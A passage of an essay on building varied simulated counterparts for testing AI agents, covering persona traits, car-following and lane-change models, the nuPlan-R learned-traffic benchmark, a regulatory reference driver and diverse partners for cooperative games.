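A trait may seem harmless only because the pilot was small. With 50 runs at each of two levels, a trait that doubles the failure rate from 5% to 10% produces a difference no larger than its standard error. The tester also has to confirm that the counterpart model displays the trait. If "impatient" customers wait as long as patient ones, an unchanged failure rate is no evidence that impatience is harmless.

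For the remaining traits, the tester needs to know how common each one is, from service logs, surveys or observation, and how often the traits occur together. By default, Khedar and colleagues make 10% of simulated customers rushed and give 5% only basic language skills. Their program draws the two traits independently, so 0.5% of customers have both. If half of the real customers with basic language skills were rushed (an invented figure), the true share would be 2.5%, five times as high. The program links some behavioral traits through hand-written profiles and rules, but these miss any real correlation that nobody thought to add.

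### Demographic and behavioral traits

Demographic traits such as age, sex and education are practical to use because official statistics give their frequencies and often show how they combine. People also ask about demographic groups directly. A regulator, for example, may want to know whether an agent works as well for people over 65, and results grouped by users' patience would not show this. Comparing demographic groups can also reveal a problem whose cause nobody had foreseen, such as a lower success rate with speakers of a particular dialect.

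Behavioral traits are closer than demographic ones to the cause of a failure. A refund might go wrong because a customer mistyped an account number, but not because of the customer's age. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill was related to fixing hidden defects and gender was not, though 36 people are too few to rule out a modest gender difference. However, no census counts behavioral traits like impatience, so testers have to estimate how common they are from logs, which leave out anyone who avoids the service.

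When a language model is given a demographic label, it may fill in the person's behavior with stereotypes. If it always acts confused by technology when it plays a 75-year-old, the tester measures how the agent handles a caricature and reports the result as the failure rate for older people. Checking personas one by one does not solve this, because one confused 75-year-old is plausible, and the stereotype appears only when all the 75-year-olds are confused. In *PersonaFactory*, 99.8% of candidate profiles passed a screen for stereotypes, but that does not rule out a stereotype across the whole set.

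Specifying behavior directly leaves less for the model to fill in. *Back in Style* (2026) replaces adjectives with observable rates, which tell the model "what to do" instead of "what you are". For example, instead of calling a customer curt, a tester might ask for a greeting in one conversation out of ten, and can then count the greetings. The paper's rates may not be realistic, though, because a sociolinguist set them by hand for eight customer types. A tester who also needs results by age can give each age group its own measured spread of behavior. The spreads will overlap, so some 75-year-olds will be quicker and more demanding than some 25-year-olds.

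### How much drivers differ

Grouping vehicles by type can hide variety in the same way. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, fitted one car-following formula to 40 human drivers on a ring road and to automated cars in ordinary traffic. The two classes differed on all five of the formula's parameters. Most human drivers had a minimum gap below 5 meters, while some automated cars kept 15 to 20. But vehicles also varied widely within each class. In one dataset, both classes averaged about 0.7 on a measure of how erratically vehicles accelerate, while individual vehicles ranged from 0.6 to 1.0.

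Zhao and Yu conclude that two individual vehicles can differ more than the average human-driven vehicle differs from the average automated one. This is a modest claim, since two extreme individuals nearly always differ more than the averages of overlapping groups. Still, a simulation with one standard human driver and one standard automated car would leave out much of the variety on the road.

In a driving-simulator study published in November 2026, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variety comes from lasting differences between drivers. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four motorway layouts, three of which had a lane reserved for automated vehicles. Each person drove their layout up to four times, for about eight minutes each time. The share of automated trucks differed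 between drives, and its order was random. The study produced 241 usable drives.

Each person drove repeatedly, so Chen and colleagues could separate differences between drivers from variation across one person's drives. Differences between drivers explained 52–61% of the variance in the main driving measures and 77% in heart rate. The layout, the share of trucks and the order of the drives together explained 2–10%.

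They also fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula behind nuPlan's responsive cars, to stretches of close following by 56 of the drivers. Typical time gaps ranged from 1.0 second at the 10th percentile to 2.4 seconds at the 90th, or 26 to 63 meters at the median speed. Giving each driver a personal time gap only slightly reduced the error in predicting other stretches of driving, from 0.352 to 0.339, because each person's gap also varied a lot between stretches. A realistic simulated driver therefore needs a habitual gap and some variation around it.

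The exact values may not hold on real roads. Most participants were university students, 51 of the 63 were under 30, and people tend to underestimate distances in virtual reality. The four drives also usually took about 45 minutes in total, so someone who happened to be in a hurry that day would look like a habitually fast driver. Testers can use the study as evidence that following distance should differ between simulated drivers, but they need recordings of real traffic to set the distances.

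### A specification for one test

Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent that asks its user before running a command. A specification for the test might look like this, though the targets and pilot results here are invented.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 0.5% of sessions end with the agent destroying data that the user wanted to keep |
| Role | Supervisor, who approves or refuses each command |
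| Differences between people | Programming skill, because a beginner may not recognize a dangerous command; checking habit, because a user who looks only at finished work cannot stop a deletion |
| Variation within a person | Number of requests already answered, because people stop reading them; hurry, because it shortens each check |
| Traits the pilot ruled out | Politeness and slang |
| Frequencies | Logs for session length and refusals, plus a survey of the same users for skill and habits, to show how the traits combine |
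| Runs | 12,000 sessions, 4,000 at each of three skill levels, weighted by each level's real share |
| Comparison with the current version | The same simulated users and tasks |

The choice of simulated supervisor can determine whether an agent meets its target. Suppose the agent proposes a destructive command in 1% of sessions. If the supervisor refuses nine out of ten of these commands, the agent destroys data in 0.1% of sessions and easily meets the target. But Anthropic's testers approved 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% after 50 requests. If supervisors do the same, and 70% of the commands come early and 30% after 50 requests, they approve 0.7 × 83% + 0.3 × 95%, or about 87%, of them. The agent then destroys data in 0.87% of sessions and misses the target.

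The result could also depend on the programmer's skill. If programmers caught dangerous commands as often as participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed hidden defects, the agent would destroy data in 0.43% of sessions with advanced programmers and 0.83% of sessions with beginners. It would meet the target only with advanced programmers.

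## Simulating different drivers in traffic

Simulated traffic often starts from a formula for how a driver speeds up and slows down behind the car ahead. nuPlan's responsive cars use the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. In 2000, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. At every instant, the model turns a car's speed *v*, its gap *s* to the car ahead and the speed Δ*v* at which it is closing that gap into an acceleration:

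acceleration = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

*s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Five parameters describe the driver. The desired speed *v*₀ is how fast the driver goes on an empty road. The time gap *T* is how many seconds behind the next car the driver likes to stay, and the minimum gap *s*₀ is the distance left when both cars stand still. The driver's maximum acceleration is *a*, and the driver's comfortable braking is *b*. The desired gap *s*\* depends on the last four parameters and grows when the car is catching up with the one ahead. On an empty road, the actual gap *s* is huge, so the last term in the brackets vanishes and the acceleration falls to zero as the car reaches its desired speed. In traffic, the car brakes when the actual gap is much shorter than the desired one.

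*The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, an online guide to the model, describes careful drivers by a long time gap, and aggressive ones by a short time gap combined with high values of *v*₀, *a* and *b*. It gives realistic time gaps as 0.8 to 2 seconds, sometimes less, and realistic accelerations as 0.8 to 2.5 meters per second squared. Two invented drivers near the ends of these ranges might look like this:

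| | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Desired speed *v*₀ | 30 m/s | 40 m/s |
| Time gap *T* | 2.0 s | 0.8 s |
| Minimum gap *s*₀ | 2 m | 2 m |
| Highest acceleration *a* | 0.8 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking *b* | 1.8 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

Suppose both drivers are traveling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 40 meters behind a car traveling at 23 m/s. The cautious driver wants a gap of 2 + 50 + 20.8 = 72.8 meters, so he brakes firmly, with an acceleration of 0.8 × (1 − 0.48 − 3.32), or about −2.2 m/s². The aggressive driver wants only 2 + 20 + 10 = 32 meters, so he speeds up at 2.5 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.64), or about +0.5 m/s². An agent trying to merge into the gap would find it opening in front of the cautious driver and closing in front of the aggressive one.

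Both drivers are still idealized, because neither has a reaction time or ever misjudges a distance. Treiber and Kesting, in *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, write that the model is closer to adaptive cruise control than to a human driver, as its emergency braking shows. A car doing 20 m/s, 50 meters from a stopped vehicle, has to brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid hitting it. The model squares that minimum and divides it by *b*, so with *b* at 2 m/s² it brakes at about 8 m/s² until the danger is over. Treiber and Kesting want a traffic model to be free of accidents because it should describe normal driving, and accidents nearly always come from exceptional mistakes. That makes sense for studying traffic jams, but a safety test also needs drivers who look up too late. Testers can add reaction times and errors of judgment to the formula.

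### Changing lanes

The IDM only covers driving within a lane, so simulators need a separate rule for changing lanes. A common one, MOBIL, allows a change that meets two conditions. The change must not force the car behind in the new lane to brake too hard (4 m/s² is a typical limit), and it must be worthwhile. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* explains that the second condition weighs the driver's own gain against other drivers' losses, and a "politeness factor" sets how much those losses count.

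Suppose changing lanes would let a driver accelerate by an extra 0.5 m/s² but reduce the other drivers' acceleration by a total of 0.8 m/s². The driver changes lanes only if the gain exceeds that loss multiplied by the driver's politeness factor by at least 0.2 m/s². A driver with a politeness factor of zero changes lanes, since 0.5 is more than 0.2. With a factor of 0.5, the driver stays, because the gain would have to be at least 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 m/s². Giving drivers different politeness factors therefore varies how often they cut in. nuPlan's responsive cars have no lane-change rule of this kind.

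### Adding variety

The simplest way to vary the traffic is to define a few classes of driver. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity and reproducing it within traffic simulation* (Makridis, Anesiadou et al., 2021) sorts 20 volunteers into mild, normal and dynamic drivers. The volunteers took turns driving the same diesel car over a year, so differences between engines played no part. A clustering algorithm grouped them by how briskly they accelerated, given the car's speed and capability, at moments when they seemed free to accelerate.

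Only one of the 20 drivers fell into the dynamic class. That is consistent with a true share anywhere between about 0.1% and 25%, so the study cannot be used to set the class's population weight. The classes also overlap considerably. Makridis and colleagues drew a new value from the class's distribution each time a simulated driver accelerated, and the dynamic driver was faster than the mild one in only 70% of cases. The simulated drivers differ in how they accelerate on an open road, but not in following distance.

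A finer method gives each simulated driver its own parameters. To find realistic values, researchers *calibrate* the model, which means adjusting its parameters until the simulated cars move like recorded ones. In *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, Zhang and Sun (2022) compared several ways of doing this, using drone recordings of ten cars and ten trucks on German highways. Pooled calibration fits one set of values to all drivers. Unpooled calibration fits each driver separately, so values based on a short recording may reflect its quirks rather than the driver's habits. Zhang and Sun prefer hierarchical calibration, in which each driver's values come from a shared population distribution. This brings the estimates for drivers with little data closer to the rest, and a tester can draw as many new drivers from the distribution as the simulation needs.

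In the version of the model that Zhang and Sun recommend, pooled calibration gave car drivers a single time gap of 1.13 seconds, although one of the ten real car drivers had a gap of about 2.6. Pooled calibration can only treat such differences as random error. Its typical error in acceleration was 0.39 m/s² for cars and 0.35 for trucks, compared with 0.20 in the hierarchical version. A tester who added this larger error to the simulation as noise would turn lasting differences between drivers into erratic variation within each simulated driver.

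Some noise is still necessary because people don't drive exactly as a model predicts, even when it is fitted to their own driving. In *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, Kesting and Treiber (2008) found that calibrated models missed the recorded driving by 11% to 30%, partly because a driver's style changes during the drive. Many simulators imitate this by adding an independent random amount to the acceleration at each time step, but real deviations last longer. Zhang and Sun found that they were still strongly correlated after about 1.5 seconds, and that the correlation disappeared only after about five seconds.

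The difference matters because independent errors soon cancel out. If errors are typically 0.2 m/s², time steps last 0.2 seconds, and the driver makes no corrections, independent errors typically change the car's speed by 0.2 m/s after five seconds. Errors of the same size that persist as Zhang and Sun describe change it by about 0.75 m/s. A simulated car with persistent errors can therefore drift toward the car ahead for a few seconds, as a person's might, instead of just jittering as it would with independent errors.

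### Drivers who do not exist

Drawing each driver's parameters independently gives many simulated drivers unrealistic combinations of values, even when each parameter has a realistic distribution. In *Correlated Parameters in Driving Behavior Models*, Kim and Mahmassani calibrated car-following models to individual drivers in traffic recordings and found statistically significant correlations between the parameters.

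Suppose, as an extreme example, that 10% of drivers are aggressive and all of them combine a short time gap, hard acceleration and hard braking, while everyone else has none of these traits. If a simulator draws the three traits independently, only 0.1% of its drivers have all three, and about 27% have one or two, which no real driver in this example does. One of these unrealistic combinations, which Treiber and Kesting call "sluggish, yet tailgating", also makes traffic less stable, so it can cause stop-and-go waves that the agent would not meet with the real mix of drivers.

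Real traits are less tightly linked than this, and some sluggish drivers surely tailgate. A tester can keep the actual combinations by drawing all five of a driver's parameters together from a calibrated sample. But with a sample of 20 drivers, the simulation would repeat the same 20. Sampling from a joint distribution, such as Zhang and Sun's, produces new drivers and preserves the correlations, if the calibration sample was large enough to estimate them.

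It's also easy to mistake correlations from calibrating a single driver for correlations across drivers. Suppose a driver follows at a steady 25 m/s with a gap of 30 meters. Leaving aside the effect of the desired speed, a minimum gap of 2 meters with a time gap of 1.12 seconds fits this perfectly, but so does a minimum gap of 5 meters with a time gap of 1.0 second. The calibration will therefore show a negative correlation between the two parameters. This correlation reflects uncertainty about one driver's values and isn't evidence about whether people who stop close to the next car also follow at a longer time gap. The correlation matrices that Zhang and Sun print for single drivers reflect the same kind of uncertainty.

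Recordings can also lack the information needed to estimate a parameter. The vehicles that Zhang and Sun selected were in stop-and-go traffic, where nobody could drive as fast as they liked. As a result, the pooled calibration gave car drivers a desired speed of only 12.2 m/s (44 km/h) on a German highway. This does little harm when simulating the jam, but with the same value on an open road, simulated cars would still drive no faster than about 44 km/h.

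### When the traffic is right and the encounters are wrong

Engineers have often calibrated simulators to traffic flow, meaning how many vehicles pass a point each hour, how fast they go and how densely they pack the road. Flow is easy to measure, but engineers can infer little from it about individual drivers. If every driver keeps a time gap of 1.5 seconds and each car takes another 0.2 seconds to pass the detector, about 2,100 cars go by in an hour. If half the drivers keep 0.8 seconds and the other half 2.2, the count is the same. A simulator can therefore match this count whether half its drivers tailgate or none do.

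Treiber and colleagues showed that a simulation needs little variety among vehicles to produce realistic traffic jams. They gave all vehicles identical parameters and reproduced the main patterns of congestion on several freeways by changing only the time gap from one stretch of road to another. They expected a closer numerical match to require different types of driver and vehicle. According to a TU Berlin text on traffic simulation, simple rules make cars change lanes too often, and within one second instead of three to five, yet still produce the correct relation between flow and density. These unrealistic lane changes would affect an agent that has to share the road with those cars.

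*A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy is lost when a simulator is calibrated to traffic flow alone. An automated car recorded its surroundings for half an hour on expressways in Changchun, China, and the researchers rebuilt the ten-kilometer route in a commercial simulator. They compared a method that matched only the flow with their own, which also adjusted following distances, the gaps drivers accept when changing lanes, and how often somebody cut in front of the automated car after first matching the flow. Both methods reproduced following distances about equally well, but the researchers' method was better at reproducing lane changes and cut-ins, which depend more on each driver's intentions and preferences.

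The size of the gains is less clear. Hu and colleagues report that their method cut the total error in vehicle behavior, but they give the reduction as 83.5% in their results section and 96.9% in their conclusion. They also tested the method on a single route and judged it largely by the same quantities they had tuned. Two of the four flow measures became slightly worse. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for a tester who wants to know how an agent handles cut-ins, but it might not be for a road planner.

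### Traffic that learns from recordings

Writing rules for every kind of interaction is laborious. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that rules like the IDM and MOBIL capture traffic as a whole but not the full range of individual behavior. The alternative is to train a neural network on recordings of drivers. In the simplest method, behavior cloning, the network learns to predict what the driver did in each recorded situation by reducing its error, usually measured as the squared difference between the predicted and actual actions.

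A model trained to minimize squared error can end up simulating an average driver. If half the drivers in a situation brake at 4 m/s² and the other half do not brake, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 2 m/s², which matches neither group. Newer traffic models avoid this by learning a distribution of possible actions and sampling from it.

A *next-token model* predicts driving much as a language model predicts text. It divides motion into short standard pieces and learns how likely each piece is to come next, given the map and what all the cars have just done. The simulator draws one piece for each car, moves the cars, and repeats. In the braking example, a car simulated by a well-trained model would brake hard in about half the runs and carry on in the others. A *diffusion model* is trained to remove random noise that has been added to recorded paths. To create traffic, it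 starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until each car has a plausible path, and it produces different paths when it starts from different noise.

Neither method requires anyone to define an aggressive driver. If people who follow closely also accelerate hard, the network can learn that pairing from the data, which avoids the mismatched habits that result from drawing each habit independently. But a network given only the last few seconds of driving cannot distinguish a habitual tailgater from an occasional one, so a simulated driver can tailgate one moment and turn timid the next.

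A network also cannot learn a reaction that no driver in the recordings needed, and a collection the size of nuPlan's will hold few serious accidents, if any. The recorded drivers were responding to a car with a person at the wheel, so the network has to extrapolate if the agent under test brakes for no visible reason or hesitates in the middle of a junction. The network's small errors can also lead the simulated traffic into situations unlike the recorded ones, where it makes larger errors. Peng and colleagues give this as one reason many learned models become unstable in long closed-loop runs.

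### How nuPlan-R works

Peng and colleagues built nuPlan-R to test how driving planners perform when learned traffic replaces nuPlan's rule-based cars. They kept nuPlan's scenes and score, and trained a diffusion model using the Nexus architecture to drive the surrounding vehicles.

An ordinary diffusion model produces a whole path at once, so the other cars cannot respond if the tested car does something unexpected halfway through. Nexus gives every car at every moment its own level of noise. The past has little noise because it is already known, and the future has a lot. As the simulation advances, new noisy moments replace the finished ones. Ten times per second, the network treats the tested car's latest position as known and generates the other cars' next movements in response.

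The program scores each vehicle on how close it is to the tested car, how much their speeds differ and how far their directions diverge, with crossing traffic scoring higher than parallel traffic. Only the vehicles with the highest scores react, and the rest replay the log. This saves computing time and keeps most of the scene close to the recording. A final step smooths the paths of the reacting cars.

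To test whether the simulated traffic resembled real traffic, Peng and colleagues ran eight-second simulations on nuPlan's hard set, a selection of unusual scenes, with the same planner in the tested car each time. They compared the simulations with the recordings on time to collision (the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course) and on the pattern of paths, grouped by shape and motion. A lower score on either comparison means a closer match. They measured diversity by how much the paths differed in endpoint, length and curvature.

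| Traffic | Mismatch in time to collision | Mismatch in paths | Diversity | Vehicles off the road | Collisions with the tested car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | – | 0.988 | 4.36% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 6.15 | 2.52 | 0.841 | 0% | 2.33% |
| Nexus | 1.80 | 2.17 | 0.975 | 5.53% | 1.75% |
| nuPlan-R | 1.49 | 1.84 | 0.987 | 4.79% | 1.45% |

The IDM cars kept longer times to collision than real drivers do. They nevertheless hit the tested car more often than the learned cars did, because they react only to the vehicle ahead in their own lane. In one junction scene, an IDM car continues into the tested car's path, while the learned car adjusts its turn to avoid it. The IDM cars never left the drivable area, but the recorded cars are counted as leaving it 4.36% of the time, so nuPlan-R's rate of 4.79% is closer to the recordings.

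The learned traffic is clearly the more realistic of the two by these measures. Its small advantage over plain Nexus is harder to interpret, because nuPlan-R leaves some cars on log replay, and replayed cars resemble the recordings by definition. The diversity figure rises when cars take different routes through a junction, but traffic could score well on it even if all the drivers were equally attentive or none of them habitually tailgated.

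### What happened to the planners

Peng and colleagues then ran eight planners and the human driver's recorded path through both kinds of traffic. They used a random selection of scenes as well as the hard set. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
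| IDM | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.29 | 90.48 | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| GC-PGP | 56.46 | 59.79 | 42.80 | 46.13 |
| UrbanDriver | 60.92 | 66.19 | 49.06 | 55.71 |
| RasterModel | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 |
| PlanTF | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |

PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that proposes several paths along its lane, sets the speed with the IDM, simulates each option and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction. The planners below them in the table learned to drive from recordings. On the hard set, PDM-Closed beat Diffusion-Planner by more than six points among IDM cars but lost to it by more than eight in learned traffic, so the choice of simulated traffic would have changed which planner a developer picked. On the random set the gap narrowed, but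 PDM-Closed stayed ahead.

The recorded human's scores show that rigid counterparts can make a good driver look bad. Among IDM cars, the human scored 68.80 on the hard set, below PDM-Closed and no better than Diffusion-Planner. The score was low because the human's path was a replay and could not adapt when the IDM cars failed to give way as the real drivers had. In learned traffic, the score rose by 17 points. Part of that rise may come from the replayed cars that nuPlan-R keeps, since a recorded path fits best among recorded neighbors. The network also receives goals for the cars it controls, and if these come from the recording, they would make the traffic more like what really happened.

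### Whether the new ranking is right

Peng and colleagues conclude that nuPlan-R is fairer and brings out the strengths of learned planners. Another possible explanation is that Diffusion-Planner, which now wins, is a diffusion model with a similar network design to the one that generates the new traffic. Diffusion-Planner also predicts what the surrounding cars will do, and cars driven by a similar model may be easy for it to predict. Planners built on the IDM may have had the same kind of advantage in the old traffic, as Karnchanachari and colleagues warned.

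The other scores count against a simple version of this explanation. PlanTF does not use diffusion, yet it gained 13 points on the hard set, almost twice as many as Diffusion-Planner. PlanTF also learned from human driving, so a planner might still benefit from sharing training data with the traffic. Shared data alone is not enough, because RasterModel is also a learned planner and its score fell on both sets. The results are consistent with planners scoring better in realistic traffic when they drive more like people, but also with planners doing better among cars trained on similar data. Testing in a third kind of traffic, such as a next-token model trained on another company's recordings, would help distinguish these explanations.

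The scores do not measure crashes alone, because other serious faults can also cut a planner's score for a scene to zero. Peng and colleagues separately report the *success rate*, the share of scenes with a score above zero. On the hard set in learned traffic, it was 84.19% for Diffusion-Planner and 80.88% for PDM-Closed, or 229 and 220 of 272 scenes. This nine-scene difference is about as large as its standard error if we treat the two sets of runs as independent, so the totals do not establish that Diffusion-Planner fails less often. A scene-by-scene comparison could give a firmer answer.

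The success rates also show that Diffusion-Planner's 8.4-point lead in overall score comes mostly from the quality of its driving, which includes safety margins but also progress, speed and comfort. In the scenes where each planner scored above zero, Diffusion-Planner averaged about 90 points and PDM-Closed about 83. This difference accounts for roughly 5.5 points of the lead, and avoiding outright failures accounts for only about 2.9. Diffusion-Planner is much further ahead, by 64.70% to 46.69%, in the share of scenes where every core aspect of the driving scored above one half.

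In learned traffic, the recorded human driver scored zero in 23 of the 272 scenes, compared with 43 for Diffusion-Planner and 52 for PDM-Closed. The human's original drives presumably did not include 23 serious failures, so most of those zeros must come from the simulation or the scoring. The planners' zeros could include a similar number of false alarms, so a tester could not convert either planner's count into a crash rate. Estimating a crash rate requires a model of human error and realistic weights for rare events.

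### The reference driver

Regulators also use a simulated human driver, but as a benchmark for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. Such a system must not cause a collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To determine what was preventable, the regulation's guidance compares the system with a "competent and careful human driver" in the same situation.

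For a car that cuts in from the next lane, this *reference driver* takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 m/s². If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 meters before braking, 5.5 meters while the braking builds up and 3.9 meters after that, for a total of about 21 meters. If that car cuts in 30 meters ahead, the reference driver avoids it, so the automated system must too. If it cuts in 15 meters ahead, the reference driver would also crash, so the guidance does not count the collision as preventable. A 2022 amendment added a second model, which begins to brake gently while the danger is still building.

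The reference driver stands in for the agent under test, not for a counterpart. As a benchmark, it should be the same for every manufacturer and should describe a good driver, since a system that only matched a distracted driver would be a poor candidate for approval. But if a tester also used the reference driver for every other car, all the cars behind the agent would start braking within 1.15 seconds of a danger, and the test would not show what happens when the agent stops suddenly in front of a driver reading a message.

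## Building varied partners for cooperative tasks

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) explains why conventions make it hard to work with a stranger, using an example like this one. Two people walk toward each other in a narrow corridor, and they get past each other only if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. Either convention works perfectly among people who share it, but a stranger may follow the other one.

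In self-play, an agent that starts out choosing at random might, by chance, step right 51% of the time. Its partner is a copy, so stepping right succeeds 51% of the time and stepping left 49%. Training reinforces the move that succeeds more often, so the agent and its copy both step right a little more. This makes stepping right succeed even more often, until the agent never steps left. A second training run that starts at 49% produces an agent that always steps left. Each agent always gets past its own copy, but the two agents collide whenever they are paired with each other.

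Researchers measure this weakness with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. If runs are equally likely to end in either of two conventions, cross-play succeeds half the time, and less often when there are more conventions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four agents start in the middle of a small grid and head for four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Teams of self-play copies scored 990, and teams drawn from separate runs scored 77.

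An agent that has practiced with both kinds of partner can notice what the other person tends to do and adapt to it. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to produce varied partners, mostly for training agents. Testers can use the same methods to build counterpart models for evaluating a finished agent.

### One proxy for everybody

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents learned rigid conventions of this kind in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually relied on both chefs circulating in one direction, and they kept bumping into a person going the other way until the person gave in. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one and waited for the person to serve from it while the person was filling the other.

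Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with a human proxy did much better than self-play agents when both were tested with a second proxy. The advantage was smaller in a trial with 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one of three agents: one trained by self-play, one trained in a group of agents that learned together, and one trained with the proxy. The proxy-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning how the other agents behaved and working around it, which the proxy could not do.

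The proxy was also somewhat idealized. Before training it, the researchers discarded games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. They also added a rule that made it move at random whenever it had stayed in one position for three steps, whereas the people in Strouse and colleagues' later trial rarely moved.

A single network served as the proxy for everyone recorded in a kitchen. It chose each action from the current state alone, so it could start one lap clockwise and the next counterclockwise, while a real player might prefer one direction all game. The proxy thus reproduced differences between people as variation in its own behavior. According to *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, such proxies covered only a small part of the range of paths people took.

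### Partners of different skill

Strouse and colleagues' method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, uses no human data. They trained 32 agents by self-play. The agents differed only in the random numbers their networks started from. They saved three versions of each agent, called checkpoints: one before any training, one when it had reached half its final score, and one at the end. They froze all 96 checkpoints and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from them. These partners vary in their conventions because they come from separate runs, and in skill because they were saved at different stages of training.

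The range of skill among the training partners mattered a great deal. When Strouse and colleagues left out the two earlier versions of each partner, the new agent's deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. In a trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a shuffled series of agents. The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most dishes on average, and participants preferred it to those from self-play, joint training and proxy training.

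However, the weak partners in this pool differ from weak human players. An untrained network acts more or less at random, while a human beginner may understand the goal but forget to fetch a plate. A frozen partner also never improves during a game, and every partner pursues the same score. The method leaves a third of the pool untrained regardless of how many real players are beginners, so a failure rate averaged over the pool would have to be reweighted to describe real use.

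### Rewarding partners for being different

Separate training runs sometimes end in the same convention. *Maximum Entropy Population*, introduced in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), counters this by paying partners a bonus for varied behavior as well as for soup. The bonus depends on the average of all the partners' choices. If π̄(*a*) is the average probability that a partner takes action *a* in a given state, the population's entropy there is

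*H*(π̄) = −Σ π̄(*a*) log₂ π̄(*a*)

In the corridor, two partners who both always step right have an entropy of zero. If one always steps right and the other always steps left, their average is half right and half left, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Two partners who each toss a coin at every meeting also produce an entropy of 1 bit, so the bonus rewards erratic partners as well as partners with different habits.

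The Jensen–Shannon divergence separates the two cases by subtracting the partners' own average entropy from that of the population. The partners with fixed habits score one bit, and the coin-tossers score zero. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a divergence of 0.309 for a Fictitious Co-Play population and 0.336 for a Maximum Entropy one across the five standard kitchens. In one kitchen, though, two of the eight Maximum Entropy partners were nearly identical, with a divergence of only 0.005 between them.

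CoMeDi, a method that looks for partners who work badly with one another, produced the most varied population in the comparison, with a diversity score of 0.429. Zhang and colleagues' own population scored lowest, at 0.299, but the agent they trained with it did best with real people. That agent had other advantages, so the comparison does not show that diversity is useless, but a tester should not choose a partner population by its diversity score alone.

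### Partners with preferences

All the partners so far want to score as many points as possible, although some are bad at it. People may also want something else. *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, the method in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, lists events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and gives each event a random weight. A partner's private reward is the weighted sum of the events:

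private reward = *w*₁ × (onions picked up) + *w*₂ × (tomatoes picked up) + …

A partner with a negative weight *w*₁ avoids onions even when onion soup would score more points. Each such partner trains alongside an agent that pursues the ordinary score. Many sets of weights lead to the same behavior, so the program keeps only partners whose event counts clearly differ. The final pool has 36 partners, half of them from the Maximum Entropy method.

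One scripted partner only put tomatoes in the pot, and an earlier agent had spoiled its soup with onions. Paired with this partner, agents from three older methods scored between 16 and 23 points. The new agent scored 278, although the script was not in its training pool.

Sixty volunteers, in five groups with one kitchen each, then played with the agents. In the tomato kitchen, the older agents put a wrong ingredient into a partly filled tomato pot about 0.4 times per game and never added a tomato correctly. The new agent made 0.2 wrong additions and 1.4 correct ones. With people who cooked onions, it scored about as well as the others, so learning to respect unusual preferences did little to lower its score. The volunteers had first played freely, without being told to score highly, which probably brought out behavior that a trial focused on points would miss.

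This method can only produce preferences about events on the list. It would miss someone who hates being crowded unless the designer included the distance between the chefs. The paper proves that every fixed way of playing has a private reward that reproduces it, but the proof does not cover people who learn during the game.

### Generated partners and adversarial search

A generative model can produce more partners than the researchers trained. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to compress a recorded game into 16 numbers and another to reconstruct a player's actions from them. Drawing new numbers gives a new partner, often a blend of the recorded ones. The recordings came from games between Maximum Entropy partners, so a human habit those partners lacked is likely to be missing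 from the blends too.

In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) sort compressed games into clusters that each represent a type of partner. During a game, their agent keeps a weight for each type and raises the weights of those that best predict what its partner just did. It then redistributes a small fraction of the total weight equally among the types. With two types and a 5% share, neither weight can fall below 2.5%, so the agent can still switch if its partner starts behaving differently.

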